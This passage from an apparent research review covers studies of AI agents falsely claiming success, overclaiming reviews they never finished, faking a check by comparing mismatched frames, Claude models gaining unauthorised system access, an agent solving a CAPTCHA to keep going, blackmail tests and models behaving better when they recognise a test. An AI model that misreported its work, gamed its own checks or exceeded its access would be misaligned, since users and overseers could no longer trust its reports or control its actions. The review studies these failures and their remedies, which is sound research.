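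Filtering helped less than adding good examples. It removed sensible discussions of AI along with the sinister ones, which left the model with little guidance in such scenes. The good examples often showed an AI considering the harmful option and explaining why it chose otherwise, much like the transcripts with ethical reasoning that worked best for Kutasov and colleagues.

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action on 34% of the matched questions, and the model pretrained on more examples of good AI behaviour did so on 9%. But the model pretrained on more text about badly behaved AIs now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train away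 from it. They had the resources for only one training run per condition, and models of this size can't carry out the long tasks with tools in which Claude 4 failed.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a more capable model, similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

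On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents led to similar behaviour on most tests. In tests with tools, where models could cheat on impossible coding tasks or secretly break rules, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

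In the conversation tests, models trained on either set of documents scored at least as well as the model trained on neither. Both sets improved scores substantially on a version of the blackmail test, although the documents about good AIs helped more. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have worked by making alignment more prominent. This makes the missing control in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues more important, because documents about any kind of AI might have caused part of the drop from 65% to 19%.

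The two companies' results do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic's documents described a specific character, Claude, which its later training reinforced, while OpenAI's later training was on mathematics and code. OpenAI also notes that its documents may have been too few or of the wrong kind. But the results do not settle how much pretraining depictions matter in realistic tasks after extensive reinforcement learning.

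### Distress after repeated failure

Stories and forum posts also depict people who fail repeatedly and often despair. In 2025, news outlets reported that Google's Gemini had called itself a failure while struggling with a task, and in one case deleted a user's project. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied such outbursts in nine models, including Gemini and Gemma, Google's family of open models.

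Soligo and colleagues gave each model a task and then rejected every answer it gave, over conversations of three to eight turns. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, others were questions of fact or opinion, and others came from real users. Most rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right", but some were sarcastic or hostile. Another language model scored 4,000 responses from each model for negative emotional language, from 0 for none to 10 for a complete breakdown. The scores measure only what a model writes, and Soligo and colleagues leave open whether anything like a feeling lies behind it.

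The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 5 or more in over 70% of the eight-turn conversations. Every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families did so in less than 1%. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and its worst responses broke down into capital letters and rows of sad faces. The two Gemini models criticised themselves harshly but stayed coherent, while Claude wrote little more than an occasional "ugh".

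To find out where the difference came from, Soligo and colleagues compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo before and after post-training. Pretrained networks don't reliably answer in a chat format, so the researchers took 20 of Gemma's distressed responses, cut them short, reworded them and had all six networks continue them. When they cut responses to the text questions just as emotional language began, pretrained OLMo wrote a highly distressed continuation 14% of the time, Gemma 8% and Qwen 5%. On the number puzzles, all three pretrained networks had low average distress scores.

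Post-training made the model families diverge. When the puzzle text was cut off early, while it was still neutral, the pretrained Gemma expressed high distress in 2% of continuations and the post-trained Gemma in 6%. The post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo never did.

Imitation of depicted despair can explain why all three pretrained networks could write despairing text, since they had learned only to continue text, but not why Gemma expressed distress three times as often as its pretrained version. A model that merely reverted to its pretraining prior would express distress about as often as its pretrained version. Something in Google's post-training must have made despair more likely, while other developers' post-training made it less likely. Soligo and colleagues can't identify the cause because they had no access to the details of Gemma's post-training.

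The study is therefore better evidence about one developer's post-training than about reversion to depicted characters. Pretraining probably taught every model family despairing language, but only Google's models used it often. Gemma's steady decline over eight turns also resembles self-conditioning, but the experiment did not separate this from the effect of the repeated rejections.

Soligo and colleagues largely stopped the outbursts with *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the other. They paired 280 of Gemma's frustrated answers to number puzzles with calm answers to the same puzzles. After one pass through these pairs, the average share of highly distressed responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. The drop occurred for all kinds of question, not only puzzles, and Gemma's scores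 on mathematics and reasoning tests did not fall.

Training on 650 calm answers alone did not reduce the distress even on puzzles, and one variant made it slightly worse. Good examples alone were not enough, as with the 10,000 transcripts of correct conduct. The pairs also gave Gemma examples of what to avoid. But the two methods used different settings as well as different data, so the comparison doesn't prove that the bad examples made the difference.

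The repair did not teach Gemma to recover from distress. When the researchers started it from the middle of a severe breakdown, 38% of its continuations were still highly distressed, about the same as for the pretrained network. None of the models they tested recovered consistently. The calm answers in the training pairs came from conversations that had been calm throughout, so they never showed a return from distress to calm, just as robot demonstrations without mistakes never show how to recover from dropping a cup.

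### Rewards, narrow training and recognised tests

A model might also misbehave because training rewarded it for completing tasks. It would then do harm when harm helped finish a task, even if its pretraining text contained no villains. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. In OpenAI's experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code improved behaviour on every conversation test except blackmail.

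Some real incidents fit training that rewards finished tasks better than they fit imitation of science fiction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards, and in three cases a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic blames its own security failures, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This account of the models' behaviour doesn't explain its origin, but one would expect training that rewards finished tasks to produce an agent that pushes too hard to finish them. Reversion to depicted characters may have little to do with these incidents, even if it explains the blackmail.

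Poor generalisation is a simpler explanation for both. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey agrees with Kutasov and colleagues that training leaves gaps, but his account makes their most successful results, in which advice to users improved conduct in quite different scenes, look less typical. Poor generalisation alone doesn't predict what the model will do in the gaps, whereas the persona theory does, and the paperclips and the effect of the AI's name are evidence for that prediction.

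Tests can also mislead because models recognise them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When researchers weakened the internal activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%, so some of the improvement had come from recognising the test. The low rates after training on test-like scenes may mislead for the same reason, since such training gives a model plenty of practice at recognising tests.

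Recognition could also make a model look worse than it is. If Claude 4 continued the blackmail prompt as a drama because the prompt resembled one, it might have behaved better in a real office with less convenient secrets. Kutasov and colleagues did not vary how dramatic the scene was. An experimenter could keep the threat and the opportunity for blackmail the same, place both among weeks of ordinary email, and check whether the blackmail rate falls. If it did, repeating the test with the recognition signal weakened would help show whether the model had stopped following a story or had only become better at recognizing a test.

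## Software agents after the main step is done

A *software agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a customer database. A surrounding program, the *harness*, carries out the model's commands, returns the results, and ends the run when the model signals that it is done or runs out of time. Every agent therefore has to decide when its work is finished, while few will face a scene like the blackmail test. Published records of similar work by people tend to stop at the main result, as the cup clips do, so they probably show little of the work that comes after it.

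### Four bad endings

An agent may stop too early. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) describe one that had to repair a simulated phone's internet connection and reach at least 200 megabits per second. The agent ended the run even though the measured speed was 27.5.

A software agent may also report a result that doesn't exist. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a case in which an airline's agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of this.

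Sometimes an agent skips a check and builds on the unchecked result. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested agents on routine office and personal tasks, including booking a flight. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that clicked "Pay", did not look at the page again, and wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. The page still showed the payment form. After another click, the agent described a reservation page it had never seen, added two flights to a real calendar, and told the user the booking was complete.

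Finally, an agent may carry on when it should stop. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, gave GPT-6 Astra a task that led to a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of the harnesses ended the run there. The third twice sent a generic message to continue working, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed it. Only that run earned credit on the benchmark.

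### False success in customer service

*False success* is an agent's report that a task is complete when the recorded state shows it is not. To count such reports, Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, which tests agents serving simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program compares the final state of the simulated system with the state the task required, so an agent can't raise its score by claiming success.

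The agents failed in 1,730 runs and reported success in 616 of those. That is 36% of failures but only about 6% of all runs.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

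A customer doesn't know which runs failed, so the share of success claims that are false may be a more useful measure. If every successful run ended with such a claim, that share was about 7% overall and about 12% in the airline and retail tasks.

Advani labelled final messages by searching for claims of success, such as "successfully" and "all set", and admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". The labels matched a manual check of 200 messages 91.5% of the time. In another 361 failed runs, the final message contained both kinds of phrase or neither. If all of these were false successes, the total would rise to about 10% of runs.

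The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Qwen tended to produce written reasoning for why the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The figure for telecom may be low because the simulated customer can also act, check the result, and report if the connection is still broken. Advani suggests that this kind of independent check suppresses false success. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the company's records, and the customer has to rely on what the agent reports.

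A result from Wang and colleagues fits this suggestion. They had models label the stage of the work at each point in the telecom tasks. Three of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, labelled finished tasks correctly only 48% to 64% of the time, and every wrong label was for an earlier stage. Leaving aside tasks that ended in a transfer to a human, these models almost never marked a task complete until the customer's words suggested the problem was solved.

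But telecom is one domain with only 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two in several ways. For example, more of its conversations may end with a transfer to a human, which Advani's labels count as an honest failure. Advani therefore treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

Advani also analysed AppWorld, a test in which agents manage email, payments and music through simulated apps. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs where the agent recorded a verdict on its own work, it recorded success. This figure leaves out 3,120 runs without a verdict and two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished. False verdicts were most common on the easiest tasks, and they often came after the agent had looked up a lot of information and changed nothing. The runs came from older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), so they are weak evidence about current agents.

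### Why model judges were fooled

Companies often use a second language model to judge whether an agent has done its job. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on a sample of the customer-service runs. The score was the probability that a judge found a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 50%. The best combination of judge and prompt scored 64%. Judges given the exact task requirements, which the agent had not seen, scored at most 63%.

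Confident language misled the raters, who judged runs that ended with a claim of success to be more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of what had actually happened. When a failed run that claimed success was paired with a failed run that admitted failure, the honest run got the higher failure score in 70% to 82% of pairs.

Tone can't be the whole explanation, however. Hiding the final message raised the best judge's score only from 58% to 64%, and removing everything the agent had written left it at 61%. The task may also be hard because the judge has to notice what is missing. If the agent never issued a refund, there is no error message, so the judge has to work out which command should be in the record and see that it isn't there.

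When Advani let each method flag 10% of runs for human review, a small statistical program that counted words and pairs of words caught 72% of false successes, while the best language-model judge caught 13%. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its accuracy dropped when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer current.

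Model judges seem to do better with narrower questions. Baek and colleagues wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task and had the judge inspect the agent's commands as well as its messages. The judge generally caught claims that had no matching action, such as a welcome email that mentioned an attached handbook when the command attached nothing.

### Failures the agent could already see

An agent that controls a robot gets camera images, which can show directly that a job has failed. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) connected two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra), to simulated robot arms and gave them 30 tasks. Reaching the goal did not end a run, so the agent had to decide when it was finished.

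Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1% of the runs it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. Of Claude Code's completion claims, 26.0% were false, as were 21.8% of Codex's. In a separate test on a real robot, Claude Code wrote a program to place three dominoes in a row, then falsely announced that the job was done without checking the spacing.

Bai and colleagues then tested the false claims from 23 of the simulated tasks by showing a fresh judge only the last images the agent had already received. The judge detected the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model as the agent, so the model could detect the failure but had not acted on it. This resembles Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily in a user's message than in their own reply. The figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the judge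 would have rejected a task that had succeeded.

Claude Code made 69.7% of its false completion claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and placement. Reporting failed actions to the agent lowered the share of failed runs that ended in a completion claim from 87.5% to 81.2%, and automatic retries lowered it to 75.0%, but neither raised the success rate. A robot can complete every grasp and placement and still leave dominoes too far apart to knock each other over.

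### Claiming to have read everything

An agent can also misreport what it did, even if its result is right. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses *overclaiming* to mean that an agent's final report claims work its own record shows it did not do.

Twelve models were given five review jobs, such as auditing a billing service's code for security flaws or checking a set of mathematical proofs. Each agent was asked in its prompt to explain what its review had covered. All the files fitted into the models' context, so no file went unread for lack of room. A file counted as read, by a lenient standard, if even one line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's tool results.

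In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The agent therefore failed to disclose the gap in 80.4% of incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs.

Some of the files that agents left unread contained defects Smyth and colleagues had planted. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

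In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required the agent to share the work among *subagents*, additional copies of the model that each handle part of a job. More runs then covered every file, but the reports did not become more honest. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, between 83% and 100% were still misleading, depending on the model.

These rates don't apply to reviews in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across connected files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made Claude models' results look worse.

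### Checks that can't fail

Agents that check their work may use a test that can't reveal the mistake. Li and colleagues reviewed 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 had failed in a harness called openJiuwen. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line jobs. Thirty-five of the runs ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of these runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy during its own checks but blamed it on something outside its work, such as a fault in its test. The official test failed the work on exactly those points.

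One task was to design the chip of an 8-bit game console so that its video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent did not have the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console to compare against. Real repairs cut the number of mismatched pixels by a factor of more than 100. The agent then removed the remaining mismatches by comparing frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its own model, and reported a perfect match. The official test found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

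Before accepting the result, the harness prompted the agent to check every requirement again, as a safeguard for this situation. The agent spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison and repeated its claim. The prompt appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the runs that Li and colleagues compared closely. In a different harness, Kimi K3 fixed the remaining defect and passed. Each harness had only one scored run, so the difference may be due to chance.

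Similar gaps remain in software that people have accepted. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents wrote for slow programs and that software projects merged into their code. A useful test for such a fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the fix had worked. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, 18 met their criterion for a real improvement, while 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. About a third of the performance tests and benchmarks used a toy workload.

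A test can be sound and still not check everything the task requires. According to *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built around coding sessions with users, scoring by tests alone can miss requirements that come up later in the session. So an agent that stops when its tests pass may have skipped part of the job.

### How often users run into this

Benchmarks use chosen tasks, so they don't show how often false reports reach people at work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find *episodes* in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and kept 16,118 of them. In a sample of 200, human reviewers judged 93% genuine.

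Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, the agent said that a feature, test or upload had worked, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. There were about 3,640 such episodes, or one for every six sessions. Some sessions probably contained several, so fewer than one in six may have been affected.

False reports could be more common than the analysis shows, because it misses cases in which the developer never noticed the false report or fixed the problem without comment. In 91.49% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself only after the developer objected.

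Inaccurate self-reporting became a larger share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, although the overall rate of episodes fell. However, when Tang and colleagues analysed command-line agents and agents built into code editors separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either group. Command-line agents had more of these episodes (26.66% compared with 20.36%) and became more common in the later data, which could account for some of the increase.

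### Carrying on after the end

In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the term *termination miss* for an agent that continues "beyond task completion". They list it separately from a *step loop*, in which an agent repeats earlier steps for no reason.

Wang and colleagues observed a mild form of termination miss. In scripted tasks, they required models to report progress at certain points and stay silent at others. When a task was over and no report was due, most models sent another one in 90% to 100% of cases. An extra report does little harm, but it suggests that a model can recognise the end of a task and still not treat it as a reason to do nothing. The robots that Jang and colleagues tested with empty instructions had similar trouble doing nothing.

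Real users also complain that agents go beyond their requests. This happened in 10.2% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, for instance when an agent changed code that the developer had only asked a question about. Not all of these cases came after the requested work was finished.

Li and colleagues saw step loops directly. The OpenHands harness ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action, and it ended 55 runs this way. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept sending an editing command without the text to insert. In one of those 48, it had already designed the repair but never managed to write any code.

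An agent that repeatedly calls a model or tool could continue indefinitely if its loop has no effective limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for such loops and confirmed 68 in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the projects searched. One was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

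Hou and colleagues studied code rather than runs, so their results show that endless loops are possible but not how often they occur. Many of the loops are also unrelated to finished tasks. For example, a program that retries until it gets a readable plan can get stuck before any work has begun. In 26 of the 68 cases, however, the loop ends only if the model produces the right output.

### Text, grading or missing checks

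A model could learn to report success falsely from training text in which every report is true. A clerk who writes "your refund has been processed" has usually just seen the refund go through, but a model trained on such messages may write the same sentence when there was no refund. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

The flight booking fits this account, because the agent described the pages that normally follow a payment. So does the finding by Smyth and colleagues that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Merely losing track of a few files would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but training that rewards confident reports could also explain it.

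A simple model shows how grading could have this effect. Suppose an agent has not finished its task. Let *q* be the probability that the grader accepts a false claim of success and gives full credit of 1, and let *r* be the credit for admitting that the work is incomplete. The false claim earns more on average whenever

*q* > *r*.

If a grader gives no credit for admissions, false claims earn more on average even when it accepts only one in twenty of them. If it accepts none, false claims and admissions both earn nothing, so the grader still doesn't teach honesty.

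According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings can make models better at convincing evaluators without a corresponding gain in accuracy. Tang and colleagues suspect that current rewards favour working code and messages that announce completion, because honest reporting is harder to measure.

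OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, which raises *r*. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet they were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have covered too few kinds of task, or grading may have been only part of the cause.

Smyth and colleagues also consider a version in which the grader is never fooled. If the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported, doing the work and reporting it as done would earn the same reward, so training could not favour one over the other. The difference would appear only when a task became long or tedious. This explanation also relies on missing states, but they are missing from the tasks used for reinforcement learning rather than from what people chose to write down.

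The AppWorld runs are some evidence against an explanation based only on recent training. The models in those runs predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning on long agent tasks, yet they recorded most of the counted failures as successes. Human ratings may have influenced these models, though.

The newest models in Wang and colleagues' telecom test tended to mark finished work as unfinished, which also doesn't fit well with a general push towards claiming success. Circumstances seem to matter a great deal. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and told it another system would handle the remaining step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was just as unfinished as before. The models may have confused having nothing left to do with the task being done.

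Missing checks in the harness can explain why a false report reaches the user, but not why the model writes it. Checks are also sometimes present, as when the robot agents had images that showed the failure and Kimi K3 was asked to check its work again. Information that the agent did not produce itself does seem to help, such as a telecom customer saying that the phone still doesn't work. Li and colleagues make a similar point about the console task, where the agent had to invent its own standard for success.

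None of these studies changes the training data, so none can show that missing depictions cause false reports. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same number of agent transcripts. The first copy's transcripts would all end in success and a confident report, while some of the second's would end with unfinished work and an accurate account of it. If the second copy made fewer false claims on new kinds of task, the content of the transcripts would be at least part of the cause.

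Training two copies of the same model on the same tasks, each with a different grader, would test the grading explanation. One grader would read only the final report, while the other would compare the report with the recorded state and give credit for accurate admissions of failure. If false claims increased only under the first grader, the reward would be responsible. Running the model on identical failed transcripts before and after this training would also show whether it already made false claims at the start.

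The role of outside checks is the easiest to test, because the test requires no model training. An experimenter could let the simulated airline customer look up the booking in half of the runs and keep everything else the same. If false successes in those runs fell from 45% of failures towards the 3% in telecom, the customer's ability to check would be the likely reason.

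## Adding failures, recoveries and endings to the training data

The studies of false reports did not change the agents' training data. Other researchers have added missing situations to the training data. Some wrote mistakes into text, while others recorded people rescuing a robot or had a stronger model take over from a weaker one. The methods differ in cost, and in whether the mistakes come from the model being trained or from someone's guess about what might go wrong.

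### Mistakes written into text

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, the player can add 74 and 24 to get 98, add 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtract 80 from 98. A finished solution lists only these three steps. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead wrote out the whole search, including failed combinations and returns to earlier positions. Programs using 12 simple search strategies produced 500,000 of these records, about 57% of which reached the target.

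Gandhi and colleagues trained two language models with 250 million parameters each, one on the searches and the other on correct solutions to the same problems. On new sets of numbers, the search model solved 51.3% of problems and the solutions-only model solved 25.7%, even though the search model's training data contained only 285,000 correct solutions, compared with 500,000 for the other model.

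However, the search model could try many combinations within one answer, while the solutions-only model had a single attempt. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by giving small models trained on each kind of record equal computation. The solutions-only model used its share to write many separate answers. A problem counted as solved if any answer was right, which is reasonable for puzzles that are easy to check but not for most tasks.

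On these terms, the solutions-only model did better at Countdown and the search model did better at Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the depth of the search. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes only three operations, but their Sudoku puzzles had about 60 empty cells, so an answer written without corrections had far more chances to go wrong.

They also found that the Countdown search model had copied the faults of its records. It hit many dead ends on the same problems as the search program. The solutions-only model found most of its answers within ten attempts. Making the search model larger did not help, because it was already close to the success rate of the program it imitated. Leaving one intermediate step out of each written search brought it roughly level with the solutions-only model. Writing out every step had apparently kept the model from doing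 some of the work internally.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got a more favourable result with shorter mistakes. A program generated their school-style word problems, so it could insert steps known to be wrong and corrections known to be right. In one problem, the number of school daypacks in a film studio depends on two other numbers. The altered solution starts to define the number of daypacks too early, stops with a special marker that means "go back", and defines one of the other numbers instead. Ye and colleagues call solutions altered in this way *retry data*.

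The program inserts a wrong start before each step with probability *p*, then another with probability *p* again, and so on. The average number of wrong starts per step is

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.5, each correct step comes with one wrong start on average. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so those trained on retry data saw fewer problems, but they still did better. On test problems that needed 23 operations, compared with at most 15 in training, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free solutions to 94% with *p* = 0.5.

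Although the models were trained on many mistakes, with *p* = 0.2 they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Skipping the wrong starts during training, so that the models never practised writing them, made little difference.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to how the errors are spread. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, and *p* is 0.5. Each correct continuation then appears about 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation picks a correct one. This may also explain why Qin and colleagues saw the opposite. Their search program followed a fixed rule, so in a given position the most likely next line was often the start of a particular dead end. Both random and systematic errors teach a model what to do after a mistake, but systematic errors can also teach it to make the mistake.

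### Adding the skill after pretraining

Ye and colleagues then asked whether a model could learn to correct itself after pretraining on data without errors. They first tried LoRA, which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of additional numbers. They also trained the whole network further. The table gives average accuracy over all their tests, many of which were easy, so the averages understate the differences on hard problems.

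| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free solutions only | 91.8% |
| Retry data from the start, *p* = 0.2 | 96.2% |
| Error-free solutions, then LoRA on retry data | 85.2% to 92.9% |
| Error-free solutions, then the whole network on retry data | 96.9% |

LoRA barely helped at best, and with few added parameters it made the model worse. Training the whole network worked, but it took as much text as the original pretraining. Using retry data for all of that text would have worked about as well.

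The models could detect many of their own errors. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the internal activity of a model trained only on correct solutions. The classifier could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, and it caught about 60% of the model's real mistakes just after the model had named the wrong quantity. But detecting a mistake did little to help the model find a correct step. When a program used this signal to send the model back for another random try, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%.

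Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections belong in pretraining. That may be too strong for ordinary language models. Tsui greatly reduced the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B with further training on corrected mistakes, but Llama's pretraining text must have contained some people correcting themselves. The models in Ye and colleagues' experiment had never seen a correction. Later training may be enough only when pretraining has already given the model some of the skill.

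Real text seldom comes with reliable errors, so Ye and colleagues also tried fake ones. At some steps of a correct solution, a program inserted the name of a randomly chosen later step, followed by the marker for going back. This requires no understanding of the problem, and some of the "mistakes" are steps the model could have taken at that point. With *p* = 0.1, average accuracy was 95.5%, close to the result with genuine errors. With *p* = 0.5, it fell to 74.6%, far below the accuracy of the model trained without errors, whereas genuine errors still helped at that rate. Perhaps so many fake errors taught the model to abandon good steps, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

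### Returning a robot to a familiar state

A program can't easily insert a convincing mistake into a recording of a robot, because a slipped cup changes what the camera sees afterwards. *RaC* instead uses mistakes that the robot's own policy makes. A person watches the robot work and takes control when it is about to fail. The person then performs a *recovery*, which brings the robot back to a state like those seen earlier in the demonstrations, and a *correction*, which completes the current part of the task and reaches a state seen later in the demonstrations.

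When a robot pushes a hanger against the outside of a shirt collar, a human operator can recover by pulling the hanger back, then correct the mistake by inserting it properly. Many intervention methods collect mostly corrections, because moving backwards looks like wasted effort. *RaC* requires operators to recover first and then correct, after which the recording ends. The researchers add the operators' actions to the training data, along with any runs the policy completed without help, and train the policy again.

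They argue that recovery is easier to learn, because there are many acceptable places to pull back to and few ways to get a hanger into a collar. Recovering also gives the policy more attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 60% of the time, at least one of three attempts succeeds in about 94% of cases (1 − 0.4³). But a policy that misjudges the collar the same way every time gains nothing from retreating, like the toilet-cleaning robot that kept returning to the position where it had been stuck.

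In *RaC*, a two-armed robot trained on about five hours of data that included recoveries hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier project, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, about 89 hours of data. The two projects used different robots and networks, so recoveries can't be credited with the whole reduction in data. When *RaC* compared training methods on the shirt task, training on full demonstrations took at least twice as much data to reach the same performance.

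*RaC* also did better than HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person takes over and only moves the task forward. But the two methods also stopped recording at different points. In a simulated assembly task, ending each recording after the intervention helped even when operators could skip the recovery, so part of *RaC*'s lead may come from when it stops recording. The paper also reports that policies from later rounds made more recoveries and succeeded more often. This is consistent with its argument but doesn't prove it, because those policies also had more data of every kind.

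Someone has to supervise the robot through repeated rounds, six for the shirt, and successful runs take longer because they include retries. Ordinary datasets are a poor substitute. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, only 3.68% of recordings contained a recovery and 16.58% contained a correction.

### Rewriting the recordings a laboratory already has

Laboratories can also use failed attempts they have already recorded. *Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) supplies the missing recoveries without running the robot again. Its method looks for a moment in a failed run from which a short movement could reach a moment in a successful run, then adds that movement, called a *bridge*, to the training data.

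One network proposes the actions that form the bridge. It learns from short stretches of recordings which actions led from one image to a later one. These stretches can also come from failed runs, because even a failed run shows how to make small movements, such as moving the gripper ten centimetres to the left. A second network, the *verifier*, predicts whether the proposed actions would reach the target image and in how many steps. The method also adds bridges between successful runs and shortcuts past detours within a single run.

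On a real robot, the resulting policies succeeded 24 percentage points more often than the best alternative at folding sweaters and 18 points more often at putting dishes in a rack, with 50 trials per task. These gains come from all the kinds of bridge together. Ren and colleagues also ran a simulated test that bears more directly on missing states. They started policies from the same randomly chosen failure states in three tasks, and in all three the policy trained with bridges recovered more often than one trained in the standard way.

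The verifier was essential. In a task where two arms pass an object between them, the policy succeeded 53.2% of the time with verified bridges and 20.4% with the same number of unverified ones. A recovery that doesn't work is worse than no recovery, because the policy copies it. Even the verified bridges were imperfect. When Ren and colleagues replayed them in simulation, 61% to 78% ended within 5 centimetres of their target, depending on the task.

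The method needs no additional robot time, but it can only recombine what the recordings contain. When the demonstrations were already nearly ideal, the gain was at most four points. Bridges are also short and run without feedback, so the robot probably can't retrieve a cup that has rolled under the table unless some recording shows how.

### A stronger model takes over

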